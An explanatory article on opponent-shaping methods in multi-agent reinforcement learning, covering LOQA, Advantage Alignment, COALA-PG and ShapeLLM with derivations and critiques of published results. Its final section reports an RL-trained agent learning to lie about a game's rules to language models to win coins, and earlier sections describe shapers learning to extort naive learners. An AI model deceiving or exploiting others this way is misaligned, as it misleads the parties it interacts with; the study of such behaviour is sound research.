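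Removing either feature made LOQA players somewhat less cooperative with each other and easier for a defector to exploit, but they still learned reciprocity. Best Response Shaping, by contrast, depended on a self-play step that amounted to sharing rewards. In LOQA, each player's update uses only its own advantage, and separately trained players performed almost as well, so shared rewards are unlikely to explain the cooperation.

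### Larger grids

On a larger grid, players need more moves to reach a coin, so a player is less likely to discover by chance the sequence of moves needed to retaliate for a theft. Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on grids from three-by-three to seven-by-seven, with three runs of each method on each grid.

Players on larger grids also collect fewer coins per time step. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied each score by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin, which is 2 moves on the smallest grid and 6 on the largest. The grids wrap around at the edges, so these distances are shorter than they would be on an ordinary board. A run passed a threshold the first time it met both of these conditions:

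| Threshold | Normalised score with itself | Normalised score against a defector | Same scores per time step, 3×3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.05 | at least −1.2 | 0.025 and −0.6 |
| Medium | at least 0.1 | at least −0.5 | 0.05 and −0.25 |
| Strong | at least 0.2 | at least −0.2 | 0.1 and −0.1 |

Every LOQA run passed the strong threshold on grids up to six-by-six, and two of its three runs did on the seven-by-seven grid. No POLA or M-FOS run passed that threshold on any grid larger than three-by-three. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster than the other methods.

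The thresholds are less demanding than their names suggest. Two players that always cooperate score 0.35 each on the smallest grid, or 0.7 after normalisation, so the strong threshold requires less than a third of the score for full cooperation. The weak threshold doesn't test for reciprocity on that grid, because a player that always cooperates would pass it. Its score of −0.31 against a defector becomes −0.62 after normalisation, well above the limit of −1.2.

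Aghajohari and colleagues also chose the thresholds with the results in mind. They set the weak and medium ones so that every method could pass, and the strong one higher because LOQA scored much better on large grids. Counting passes at the strong threshold is therefore a weaker test than it would be if they had chosen that threshold in advance. A run also counts as passing if it meets the conditions once, even if it then gets worse.

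Differences in tuning could explain part of the gap. Aghajohari and colleagues ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings from their published code on every grid. For LOQA, they mostly kept the settings from the three-by-three grid, but they enlarged the batches to 2,048 games to reduce noise, from the 512 used in the ten-run tests on that grid. Less noisy estimates may matter more on large grids, where coins are harder to reach. They suggest that POLA may need more imagined steps in complicated games, but they did not give it more in this test.

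LOQA's runs had at most two hours on one A100 GPU, while POLA's had ten, so longer training does not explain LOQA's advantage. The results are therefore good evidence that LOQA scales better than POLA and M-FOS with their standard settings, but they do not show that those methods would still fail after tuning for each grid.

### How much faster is LOQA?

The main comparison of training times, on the three-by-three grid, gives two hours for LOQA and eight for POLA. But the LOQA paper describes its own Coin Game training in two different ways:

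| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Games per batch | 8,192 | 512 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.7 | 0.96 |

Smaller batches probably explain much of the difference in time, since Aghajohari and colleagues say they reduced the batch size to 512 to run the ten players faster. LOQA was either 4 or 32 times as fast as POLA, depending on which time applies to the reported scores.

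The two discount factors also define quite different learning problems. A reward ten moves away has about 3% of its full weight with γ = 0.7 and about 66% with γ = 0.96. Retaliation in the Coin Game can take several moves, so the choice of discount factor could affect whether players learn to retaliate.

POLA's reported training time also varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues reported 24 hours for a Coin Game run, three times as long as in the LOQA comparison. Such times depend on hardware, code and the chosen stopping point, so only the LOQA paper's runs on matching hardware can be compared directly.

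Comparing the number of games each method uses avoids some of these problems. POLA simulates 1.2 million games for each real update of player 2. With the appendix's settings, a complete LOQA run of 6,000 iterations uses about 3.1 million games, about as many as POLA simulates for two or three of these updates. Even with batches of 8,192, the LOQA run would use only as many games as 41 updates in POLA. The smaller number of games clearly explains why LOQA is faster, although exactly how much faster is uncertain.

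### Where the assumption fails

LOQA can only shape an opponent whose choices depend on its action values. A program that always defects keeps defecting however severely player 1 punishes it, but the softmax still predicts that retaliation will make it cooperate more. A player that values something other than the rewards in the model would also respond in ways player 1 does not expect.

The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change which strategies are best, but it brings the action values closer together and makes the modelled player 2 more random. In the four-round example, player 2's initial probability of defecting falls from 73% to 52%. Player 1 then appears to have much less influence, so the total gradient for defecting after player 2 cooperates changes from −0.52 to +0.04. Player 1 would start to defect in response to cooperation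 instead of moving towards tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues use exp(βQ²), where the adjustable factor β can compensate for the scale of the rewards. Player 1 must choose β to suit its opponent, much as a LOLA player has to choose η.

LOQA's own experiments may also have this kind of mismatch. In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues rewarded the players for random policies, with a weight of 0.1. In a single decision, that bonus by itself favours a policy proportional to exp(10Q), which is much less random than the exp(Q) that LOQA assumes. The players still learned reciprocity, so LOQA may not need to predict the opponent's probabilities accurately as long as it predicts the right direction of change.

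In the talk, Aghajohari and colleagues listed several open problems: games with more than two players, opponents with unknown rewards, larger environments, and continuous actions, such as the amount of force a player applies. LOQA can add up exp(Q²) over every action when there are only a few discrete ones, but with continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.

In the earlier example with two numbers, this integral is easy. Player 2's return is xy − y²/2, and exp(xy − y²/2) is a bell curve centred on y = x, so Player 1 would expect y to equal x on average and would settle at its optimum, x = 2. When a neural network represents Q², the integral generally has no exact formula, and Duque and colleagues describe it as intractable. Their method, Advantage Alignment, avoids the integral by leaving out the softmax's denominator.

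## How does opponent shaping extend to continuous actions and more than two players?

When player 2 chooses a price or an amount of force instead of one of a few moves, the sum in LOQA's softmax becomes an integral. The gradient of the log-probability then contains an integral too:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b \mid s) = \nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b) - \int \hat\pi^2(b' \mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b')\,db'.$$

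A network evaluates one action at a time, so player 1 would have to approximate the integral by evaluating many actions at every time step. Player 1 would also have to know how its own policy affects the value of actions that player 2 never took, and recorded games do not contain that information.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, avoids the integral, and its formula extends to any number of players.

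### Leaving out the denominator

Advantage Alignment assumes that player 2 learns to maximise its own return and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ²). Player 2 acts at random when β = 0 and approaches a best responder as β grows.

Player 1's gradient has the same two terms as in LOQA, an ordinary policy gradient and a shaping term that contains log π̂². This logarithm equals βQ² minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The denominator depends on the state but not on the action player 2 took, so it acts like a baseline. Player 1's advantage averages zero over the actions taken in any state, and multiplying it by a quantity that is the same for all of them still gives zero on average. Player 1 can therefore leave out the denominator, and the shaping term becomes

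$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)\right].$$

This step introduces no error if the advantages are exact. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma used to explain LOQA, it gives shaping terms of +0.79 and −0.79, the same as the full softmax, while LOQA's practical version gives +0.21 and −0.57. Learned advantages do not average exactly zero, so in practice there is some error.

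### From action values to a product of advantages

As in LOQA, player 1 estimates the gradient of Q² from play, but with player 2's later advantages in place of its rewards:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k \mid s_k)\right].$$

Substituting this into the shaping term multiplies each of player 1's advantages by each later advantage of player 2. All the gradients that remain are those of player 1's own log-probabilities. Player 1 can therefore follow an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

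$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets is positive if the game has so far gone better than expected for player 1. A² is positive if the current actions are good for player 2. After a good history, player 1 becomes more likely to help player 2 and less likely to hurt it. After a bad history, the effect reverses.

The discounting in this formula does not quite follow from the derivation. Carrying the factors through gives a plain sum of player 1's past advantages, with old ones counting as much as recent ones. Duque and colleagues say their implementation uses a plain sum, divided by 1 + t to keep it from growing, because this worked better. But their settings for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game also list a separate "Advantage Alignment discount factor" of 0.9, so it is unclear which form produced which result.

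### An example

When two players choose at random in the prisoner's dilemma, as before, each earns −1.5 per round on average. If player 1 cooperates now, it earns −2 on average, so its advantage is A¹ = −0.5. Player 2 earns −0.5 on average, so A² = +1. If player 2 cooperated in the previous round, player 1 earned −0.5 on average, an advantage of +1, and if player 2 defected, player 1's advantage was −1.

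With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and counting only the previous round, the modified advantages are:

| Player 2's last move | Player 1's past advantage | Cooperating now | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | +1 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.31 | +1.31 |

Player 1 thus becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. A naive learner would use −0.5 for cooperating in both cases and gradually become more likely to defect.

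If β is below about 0.62, a single good round in the history no longer outweighs the immediate reward lost by cooperating. Player 1's cooperation then declines in both cases, but more slowly after player 2 has cooperated. LOLA behaves similarly when its assumed step size is small.

### What the method needs

The program calculates both players' advantages from recorded games and treats them as fixed numbers. It then differentiates once, and only through player 1's log-probabilities. This requires no second derivatives, simulated games or special estimators such as DiCE.

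It also makes the method easy to combine with PPO. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Replacing A¹ with A* in PPO's objective gives Proximal Advantage Alignment, which worked better than the basic version in the large Melting Pot game described below, but worse in the Coin Game and the negotiation game.

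Player 1 still needs an estimate of player 2's advantage at every time step. In the published algorithm, a second value network learns this estimate from player 2's rewards, so player 1 has to know those rewards. Duque and colleagues trained their players in self-play, where the program has access to every player's rewards. A company facing a competitor's agent would have to infer that agent's rewards.

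In the derivation, β describes how strongly player 2 responds to its action values, but in practice researchers tune it as a weight for each game. Duque and colleagues used 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in the negotiation game.

### How is it related to LOLA and LOQA?

Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as theirs, except that it multiplies each of player 1's past advantages by 1 − π̂²(b|s). As a continuous range of actions is divided into finer steps, the probability of each step approaches zero, so this factor approaches 1 and the two terms coincide.

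A second theorem presents LOLA as a form of Advantage Alignment by writing its correction as a sum of products of the two players' advantages. It assumes that the gradients of log π²(b|s), over all actions and states, are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. No policy can meet this condition exactly, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which makes the gradients for that state sum to zero when weighted by those probabilities. The proof also expands the product containing ∇₁∇₂V¹, the anticipation term that Foerster and colleagues left out of LOLA. Applying similar steps to LOLA's actual shaping term does produce products of player 1's advantages and player 2's rewards. The methods therefore resemble each other, but the theorem does not prove that they are equivalent.

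The last theorem states that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone, so every action the players take has an advantage of zero and the shaping term disappears. LOLA, by contrast, moves away from equilibria, which helped both players in the two-number game and hurt both in the tandem game. If the players in the two-number game chose only once, there would be no past advantages, and an Advantage Alignment player would stay at x = 0 like a naive learner.

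Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so players have to learn reciprocity before they settle into it. The proof also uses advantages that depend only on a player's own action, but the algorithm's advantages depend on both players' actions and can be nonzero in an equilibrium where players randomize, as in matching pennies.

### Results with two players

In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train recurrent networks that remember the whole game, on 16-round games with γ = 0.9. Over ten runs, the average policy was close to tit-for-tat, though Lee and colleagues later failed to reproduce this. In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment performed about as well as LOQA. Its players cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and resisted exploitation by a program that always defects. Training took 30 minutes on an A100 GPU.

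The negotiation game tests continuous actions. In each round, both players simultaneously request between 0 and 5 units of each item. A player who requests p units of an item that it values at v, while the other requests q, receives

$$\frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\ p+q)}.$$

Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Suppose there is one item of each kind. A greedy player requests 5 of both, while a cooperative player requests 5 of the item it values more and none of the other. Player 1's returns are then:

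| | Player 2 is cooperative | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is cooperative** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Player 1 is greedy** | 5.5 | 3 |

A player always gains 0.5 by being greedy, but when both players are greedy, they earn 3 each instead of 5. The game therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, except that players can choose any request between the two extremes.

Ordinary PPO players learned to request the maximum of everything. PPO players trained on summed rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO players exploited them. Advantage Alignment players cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with a program that always makes greedy requests. In a sample game between two Advantage Alignment players, both started out greedy and gradually became more cooperative.

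Duque and colleagues made two choices that affect how far this result generalizes. They let both players see each other's values, because Advantage Alignment uses the other player's value function and would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. Because training was unstable, they also tested the version of each player with the best return during training, not the final version. They suspect the instability arises when requests concentrate near the maximum of 5. The experiment shows that the method can find reciprocal policies with continuous actions, but not that training reliably keeps them.

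### The formula for several players

With several players, player i adds up the current advantages of all the others:

$$A^{i*}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t.$$

Each additional player adds little computation because it requires only one more advantage per time step, whereas LOLA would need to simulate a separate update for each one.

The formula does not account for which player caused a good or bad history. Suppose player 2 has just harmed player 1, so player 1's past advantage is −1, and player 1 can now take an action that benefits only player 3, by 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula lowers the advantage of this action by 0.81, even if player 3 did nothing wrong.

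Other shaping methods also have trouble with larger groups. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested LOLA and SHAPER in four repeated games with three to five players. A group with one shaper and otherwise naive learners usually earned more than a group of only naive learners, but this benefit shrank as the number of players grew. SHAPER had particular difficulty in games where players benefit from cooperating only if a majority cooperates.

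Whether adding more shapers raised total earnings depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, total earnings were highest when about a third of the players used SHAPER. They fell when shapers were the majority, because the shapers took too much from the remaining naive learners. In a game where one player has to clear snow for everyone, more shapers raised total earnings.

### Seven players sharing apples

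Duque and colleagues tested the several-player formula in Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot suite. Seven players collect apples from six bushes and earn 1 point per apple. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all when none do. Each player sees only its surroundings, as raw pixels, and can "zap" other players. The actions are discrete, so the game tests the formula with many players and difficult observations, but not with continuous actions.

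In training, five copies of the current policy played with two earlier versions. In the tests, five copies of the trained policy played with two programs that harvest greedily. The scores are apples per trained player, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1:

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
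| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

None of the other learning methods in the comparison averaged more than 0.94 either. Duque and colleagues selected the best of ten training runs and tested it 100 times, following the rules of an earlier Melting Pot contest. The scores therefore show what the method can achieve, but give little information about how a typical run performs.

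The players' behaviour depended on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced players that ate apples as fast as they could. The best test scores came from β = 1, where each player guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and ate with moderate restraint. This strategy looks more like defending territory than like tit-for-tat. At β = 2, most runs produced players that moved between bushes and left some apples on each. These players earned the most as a group, but greedy players exploited them and their test scores were poor.

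### Investing under climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a game with both continuous actions and many players. InvestESG, an existing simulation of climate-related investment, has five companies and three investors by default and runs for 100 simulated years. Each year, investors choose which companies to fund, and each company chooses what share u of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk. The company's capital is then multiplied by

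$$(1-u)(1+g)(1-XL),$$

where g is the normal rate of growth, X is the number of climate disasters that year and L is the share of capital lost in each. There are three types of disaster: extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. The probability of each type in year t is

$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1+\alpha\lambda U_t} + P_0,$$

where U is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far. The constants μ and λ set how fast the risk rises and how much mitigation lowers it. A company pays the whole cost of its own mitigation, but every company benefits from the lower risk.

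With the original settings, equivalent to α = 1, the game was not much of a dilemma. PPO agents ended up with about the same total wealth even when investors cared almost entirely about companies' environmental scores. The parameter α scales how effective mitigation is, and a proof for a simplified version of the game shows that a dilemma exists only when this effectiveness is between two thresholds. Below the lower one, mitigation isn't worthwhile even for the group, and above the upper one, a selfish company will pay for it anyway. After testing four values, the study set α to 70 for the full game, so its results describe a world where mitigation is 70 times as effective as in the original calibration.

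Over ten training runs at this setting, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with environmental incentives, and wealth was more evenly distributed between companies. But Advantage Alignment agents spent the least on mitigation of all the groups, and shaping did not lower the final climate risk. The final probability of at least one disaster was 0.48, the lowest value the simulation allows, for both Advantage Alignment and PPO agents.

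The gain in wealth seems to come more from better timing and coordination than from overcoming free-riding. Selfish companies spend too little in the usual version of this dilemma, but the PPO agents here spent more than they needed to, and at irregular times. The Advantage Alignment agents spent when the risk peaked and then stopped.

The study also varied the number of agents from two to ten while keeping the total starting capital the same. Advantage Alignment reached about the same total wealth with every number of agents except the smallest. PPO agents trained on summed rewards did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors, possibly because it became harder to tell whose actions had affected the total.

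The training setup may have contributed to these results. In the Advantage Alignment runs, all the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, which could make coordination easier. The PPO agents had separate networks because PPO performed worse with shared ones. Training also stopped after 70 million steps because longer runs gave worse results. The study did not test any other shaping method, on the grounds that LOQA cannot handle continuous actions and the others were too slow or unproven in large games.

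The study suggests that some of the cooperation comes from errors in the value networks. While players are improving, the networks lag behind and underestimate their returns, so players' past advantages are positive on average. The modified advantage then gives a positive weight to everyone else's gains, much like training on summed rewards. This bias fades as the networks catch up, but by then it may have kept the players from settling into mutual defection. If returns fall early in training instead, as when naive learners drift towards defection, the networks overestimate them and the bias works against cooperation.

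## Can shaping work through memory of past play, including in language models?

A player that remembers earlier episodes can see its opponent learning. Suppose player 2 cooperated in 30% of rounds in the first episode, 40% in the second and 50% in the third, while player 1 punished every defection. If player 1 remembers all three episodes, it can respond to this trend by continuing to punish, or by starting to defect once player 2 cooperates reliably. It doesn't need a model of player 2's learning rule because it can observe the rule's effects on player 2's behavior.

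SHAPER relied on this kind of memory, but trained its network by trying random variations of the weights. Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient for the same kind of player, called COALA-PG ("co-agent learning-aware policy gradients"). Policy gradients usually make better use of each game than random variations do.

### Long histories in parallel games

COALA-PG builds the naive learner's batch of games into each lifetime:

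1. Player 1 and a naive learner play B games side by side for T rounds.
2. The naive learner updates its policy from all B games.
3. The games restart, and player 1 keeps its memory of what happened in each of them.
4. After M such episodes the lifetime ends, and player 1 updates its own weights.

Player 1 uses the same network in all B games, but in each game the network receives only that game's history, which grows to MT rounds. SHAPER instead mixed an average of all its memories into each game. Keeping the histories separate lets the network also play single games against other shapers, where there is no batch to average over.

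### A gradient without higher derivatives

Let h be the history of game b up to round l, counted from the start of the lifetime, and let m be the number of the current episode. All the rewards r are player 1's. The gradient of its average return over a lifetime is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^b_l \mid h^b_l)\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=l}^{mT} r^b_k + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\sum_{k=mT+1}^{MT} r^{b'}_k\right)\right].$$

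The formula credits each action with the reward from the rest of the current episode in the same game, divided by B, and the reward from all later episodes, averaged over all B games. The later rewards include every game because an action in one game can affect the others through the naive learner's next update.

The proof treats the naive learner as part of the environment. Given the history, the learner's updates don't depend on θ¹, so they drop out of the derivative, just as the rules of the game do in the ordinary score-function estimator. This first gives a formula that credits every action with all later rewards in all B games. But an action in one game can't affect the others until the learner updates, so the other games' rewards in the current episode only add noise, and the proof removes them. The final formula is correct on average, but PPO follows it only approximately.

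COALA-PG estimates nearly the same gradient as LOLA-DiCE if player 1's network remembers only the current episode and the naive learner starts each lifetime with the other player's current parameters. LOLA-DiCE assumes that the learner follows its exact gradient, while COALA-PG allows for noise in the learner's updates. COALA-PG also counts the returns along the way, not only the return after the last imagined update. Meulemans and colleagues note that differentiating through the learner's update, as LOLA-DiCE does, gives more detailed information if player 1's model of the learner is accurate, but can do harm if it is not.

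### The missing factor in M-FOS

M-FOS uses almost the same formula, but without the 1/B in front of the current episode's reward. The M-FOS paper does not explain how the method handles batches, so Meulemans and colleagues took the formula from the published code.

An example with 16 parallel games shows why the factor matters. Suppose defecting in a certain situation gains player 1 a point immediately. If player 1 did this in all 16 games, the learner would become less cooperative, and player 1 would lose 3 points per game in later episodes. Defecting in only one game has about a sixteenth of that effect on the learner, so player 1 later loses about 3/16 of a point per game. COALA-PG averages the immediate gain over the games, which makes it 1/16 of a point. It therefore scores the defection at 1/16 − 3/16 = −0.125 and makes it less likely. M-FOS counts the full immediate gain, so it scores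 the defection at 1 − 3/16 = +0.81 and makes it more likely.

The error grows with the size of the batch. A player that credits each action only with rewards from the same game makes nearly the same error. When Meulemans and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient in the prisoner's dilemma, the immediate part dominated under both rules, while COALA-PG kept the two parts balanced.

### COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma

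For the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues used lifetimes of 20 episodes with ten rounds each, and 16 parallel games. They added 2 to each of the usual payoffs, so mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. The players used Hawk, a recurrent network whose computing time grows only linearly with the length of the history.

COALA-PG players that trained only against naive learners earned much more than players that used the M-FOS rule. The COALA-PG players rarely defected at the start of a lifetime, which led the learner to cooperate, and they exploited that cooperation towards the end. Players that used the M-FOS rule defected from the start.

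In another experiment, players met naive learners three quarters of the time and other shapers the rest of the time. COALA-PG players cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, although they had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced. Training does require the opponent's type, because it uses the formula above for naive learners and an ordinary policy gradient for other shapers. Without naive learners in the group, COALA-PG players defected against each other.

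Players using the M-FOS rule defected against each other even in the mixed group. But when one COALA-PG player trained with one M-FOS player and naive learners, the COALA-PG player earned 0.850 per round and the M-FOS player earned 0.853, so the COALA-PG player had led the M-FOS player to cooperate.

These results do not contradict the cooperation that Lu and colleagues found between M-FOS players. Their prisoner's dilemma used exact returns, so there was no batch of games to weigh. Meulemans and colleagues also gave both methods the same network, so they compared the gradients, not the original M-FOS design. They ran each method five times.

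COALA-PG does not have to simulate updates, but it still needs many real ones. With these settings, training one shaper takes about 123 million ten-round episodes.

### Cleaning the river

The larger test was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of a game from the Melting Pot suite. Players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. If P squares of the river are dirty, a new apple appears with probability 1 − P/3 per time step, and none appear once P reaches 3. The river starts with three dirty squares and keeps getting dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans. Players can also try to "zap" each other, and a player who is hit is frozen for five time steps.

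Against a naive learner, COALA-PG players earned more than players trained with the M-FOS rule or the rule that ignores the other games. They left most of the cleaning to the learner, which also zapped them less often. The learner still earned more than it did against players trained with the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples.

COALA-PG players that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less than the other methods' players. Each naive learner in the mixed group started as a copy of a current COALA-PG player, because learning this game from scratch would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows that COALA-PG can shape learners that already know how to play, over lifetimes of only five episodes.

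### Learning within a single game

A network with a memory can also adapt during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Weis and colleagues asked whether this could replace the naive learner's updates, so that training would not need lifetimes or a separate group of naive learners.

In one experiment, players trained on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They faced another learning player in half of the games and a random memory-one policy that never changed in the other half. Players weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so to score well they had to infer the opponent's policy from the first rounds and then adapt.

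The experiment used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy gradient method with a learned baseline. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict upcoming moves and rewards. The player uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and shifts its behaviour towards the better one. It then retrains the network on the resulting games, and repeats this 30 times. Each player maximised only its own return. The outcomes were the same for both methods, over ten runs each:

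| Opponents in training | Does the player know whom it faces? | Result between learning players |
|---|---|---|
| Random policies and learning players | No | Cooperation |
| Random policies and learning players | Yes | Mutual defection |
| Learning players only | Not needed | Mutual defection |

Variety among opponents was therefore necessary but not sufficient. In the second row the opponents are just as varied, but the player is told at the start either the random policy's five probabilities or that its opponent is a learning player, so it has nothing to infer during the game. Neither player then learns to adapt during play, which leaves the other with no adaptation to influence, and both are back in the position of naive learners.

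The third row is harder to interpret for PPI, because Weis and colleagues changed both its opponents and the games on which they pretrained its network. A2C also defected, and it had no such pretraining, so only its opponents changed.

Early in training, two learning players tried to extort each other at the start of a game, and both cooperated more as the game went on. Against most random policies, they soon switched to defecting.

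A2C was less stable when Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate players against each other without the random policies. The players first moved towards cooperation, but returned to mutual defection in some of the five runs. The A2C extorters had also learned a more irregular strategy than the PPI ones. They earned about 1.25 per round against a frozen in-context learner, compared with 0.9 for PPI and 1 for mutual cooperation. Continued training against varied opponents may keep cooperation stable, since A2C players cooperated in the mixed group.

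### ShapeLLM

SHAPER uses recurrent memory, which the transformer networks behind most language models lack. But large language models already adapt to the text in their prompt, so a written record of earlier rounds can serve as their memory. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* uses such a record in ShapeLLM, a version of SHAPER for language models.

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The prompt gives the payoffs, and the players must answer with a single letter, such as C or D. A naive learner's prompt also includes both players' last moves. The shaper's prompt adds a count of every outcome since the start of the lifetime, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". A lifetime has five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. Both players learn with PPO and train only LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model.

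After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table shows average rewards per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

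In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The shaper therefore defected almost all the time while the learner kept cooperating.

In the modified version, the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation was 6 instead of 3, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. The shaper no longer gained by exploiting a cooperator, since defecting against one still gave it only 4. With the original payoffs, the same play would have earned the shaper about 3 per round. The result shows that a shaper rewarded extra for mutual cooperation can lead a self-interested learner to it, but not that a self-interested shaper would do so. When the shaper's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated and the learner defected.

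The Stag Hunt's payoffs did not need changing, because both players earn the most, 4 each, when they hunt the stag together. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on hunting hares.

### How strong is the evidence from ShapeLLM?

The learner's score of 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma is suspiciously low, because it could guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. A shaper facing a learner that earns at least 1 cannot earn more than 3.67. The learner had stopped responding to its own rewards, possibly because it had almost stopped trying defection. Similarly, when the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both players began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the training included a bonus for varied actions. A learner that explored more might be harder to exploit.

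The study also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, but mostly left the naive learners' settings unchanged. In matching pennies, it cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of the usual value, at which they had settled on predictable play even against each other.

Within these limits, the results were consistent. The study varied the learner's initial tendency to cooperate by changing the letters that stood for the actions, and the shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner earned 0.53.

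It is less clear how much the shaper's memory contributed. In a control experiment, a naive learner also received counts of past outcomes, and the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection. But unlike the shaper, this learner had its counts reset every episode and maximised its return over single episodes. No experiment kept the shaper's long-term objective and removed its memory, although the Good Shepherd showed that a shaper can influence naive learners without memory of its own. ShapeLLM also never played against another shaper.

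### Advantage Alignment on language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train a language model to reciprocate within a game, then froze the model and let other agents learn against it. The model's memory is the text of the current game.

They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and games of ten rounds:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**.
- **Split No-Comm**, where the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values.
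- **Trust-and-Split**, the coin-dividing game with messages. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the ten coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand.

Value networks often work badly with language models, so Piche and colleagues estimated advantages by comparing games. They ran groups of games with the same random draws and subtracted the average return of the other games in the group from each game's return. This is simpler than learning a value network, but it ignores differences in how the games have gone by a given round. In half the training games, the model played against an earlier version of itself.

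The comparisons included agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and agents trained on summed rewards. In the two games without messages, they also included programs that always cooperate or always defect. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with themselves and with cooperators, and mostly stopped cooperating with defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma they played tit-for-tat, so a defector gained only in the first round. In Split No-Comm they earned about 86% of the full cooperative score, according to an early version of the paper. In Trust-and-Split, most of the trained models asked for nearly all the coins when they held the winning hand and almost none when they held the losing one.

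The shaping term was necessary for cooperation. Setting β = 0 removes it and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agents then defected in all three games even though they still trained against earlier versions of themselves. The term adds little computation, and runs on one H100 GPU took the same time with or without it, about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split.

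Two of the eight training runs in each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split ended in persistent defection. Piche and colleagues trace these failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed during text generation and those computed during training. The models' language then deteriorated until they often failed to follow the required format.

### Can another agent learn to exploit them?

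Piche and colleagues tested for exploitation in Trust-and-Split by training a new agent with ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, the agent learned to lie about the rules, claiming that its losing hand was the winning one and asking for most of the coins. The larger model accepted. In an example game, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. In the only run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, the same trick worked after about 150 training steps.

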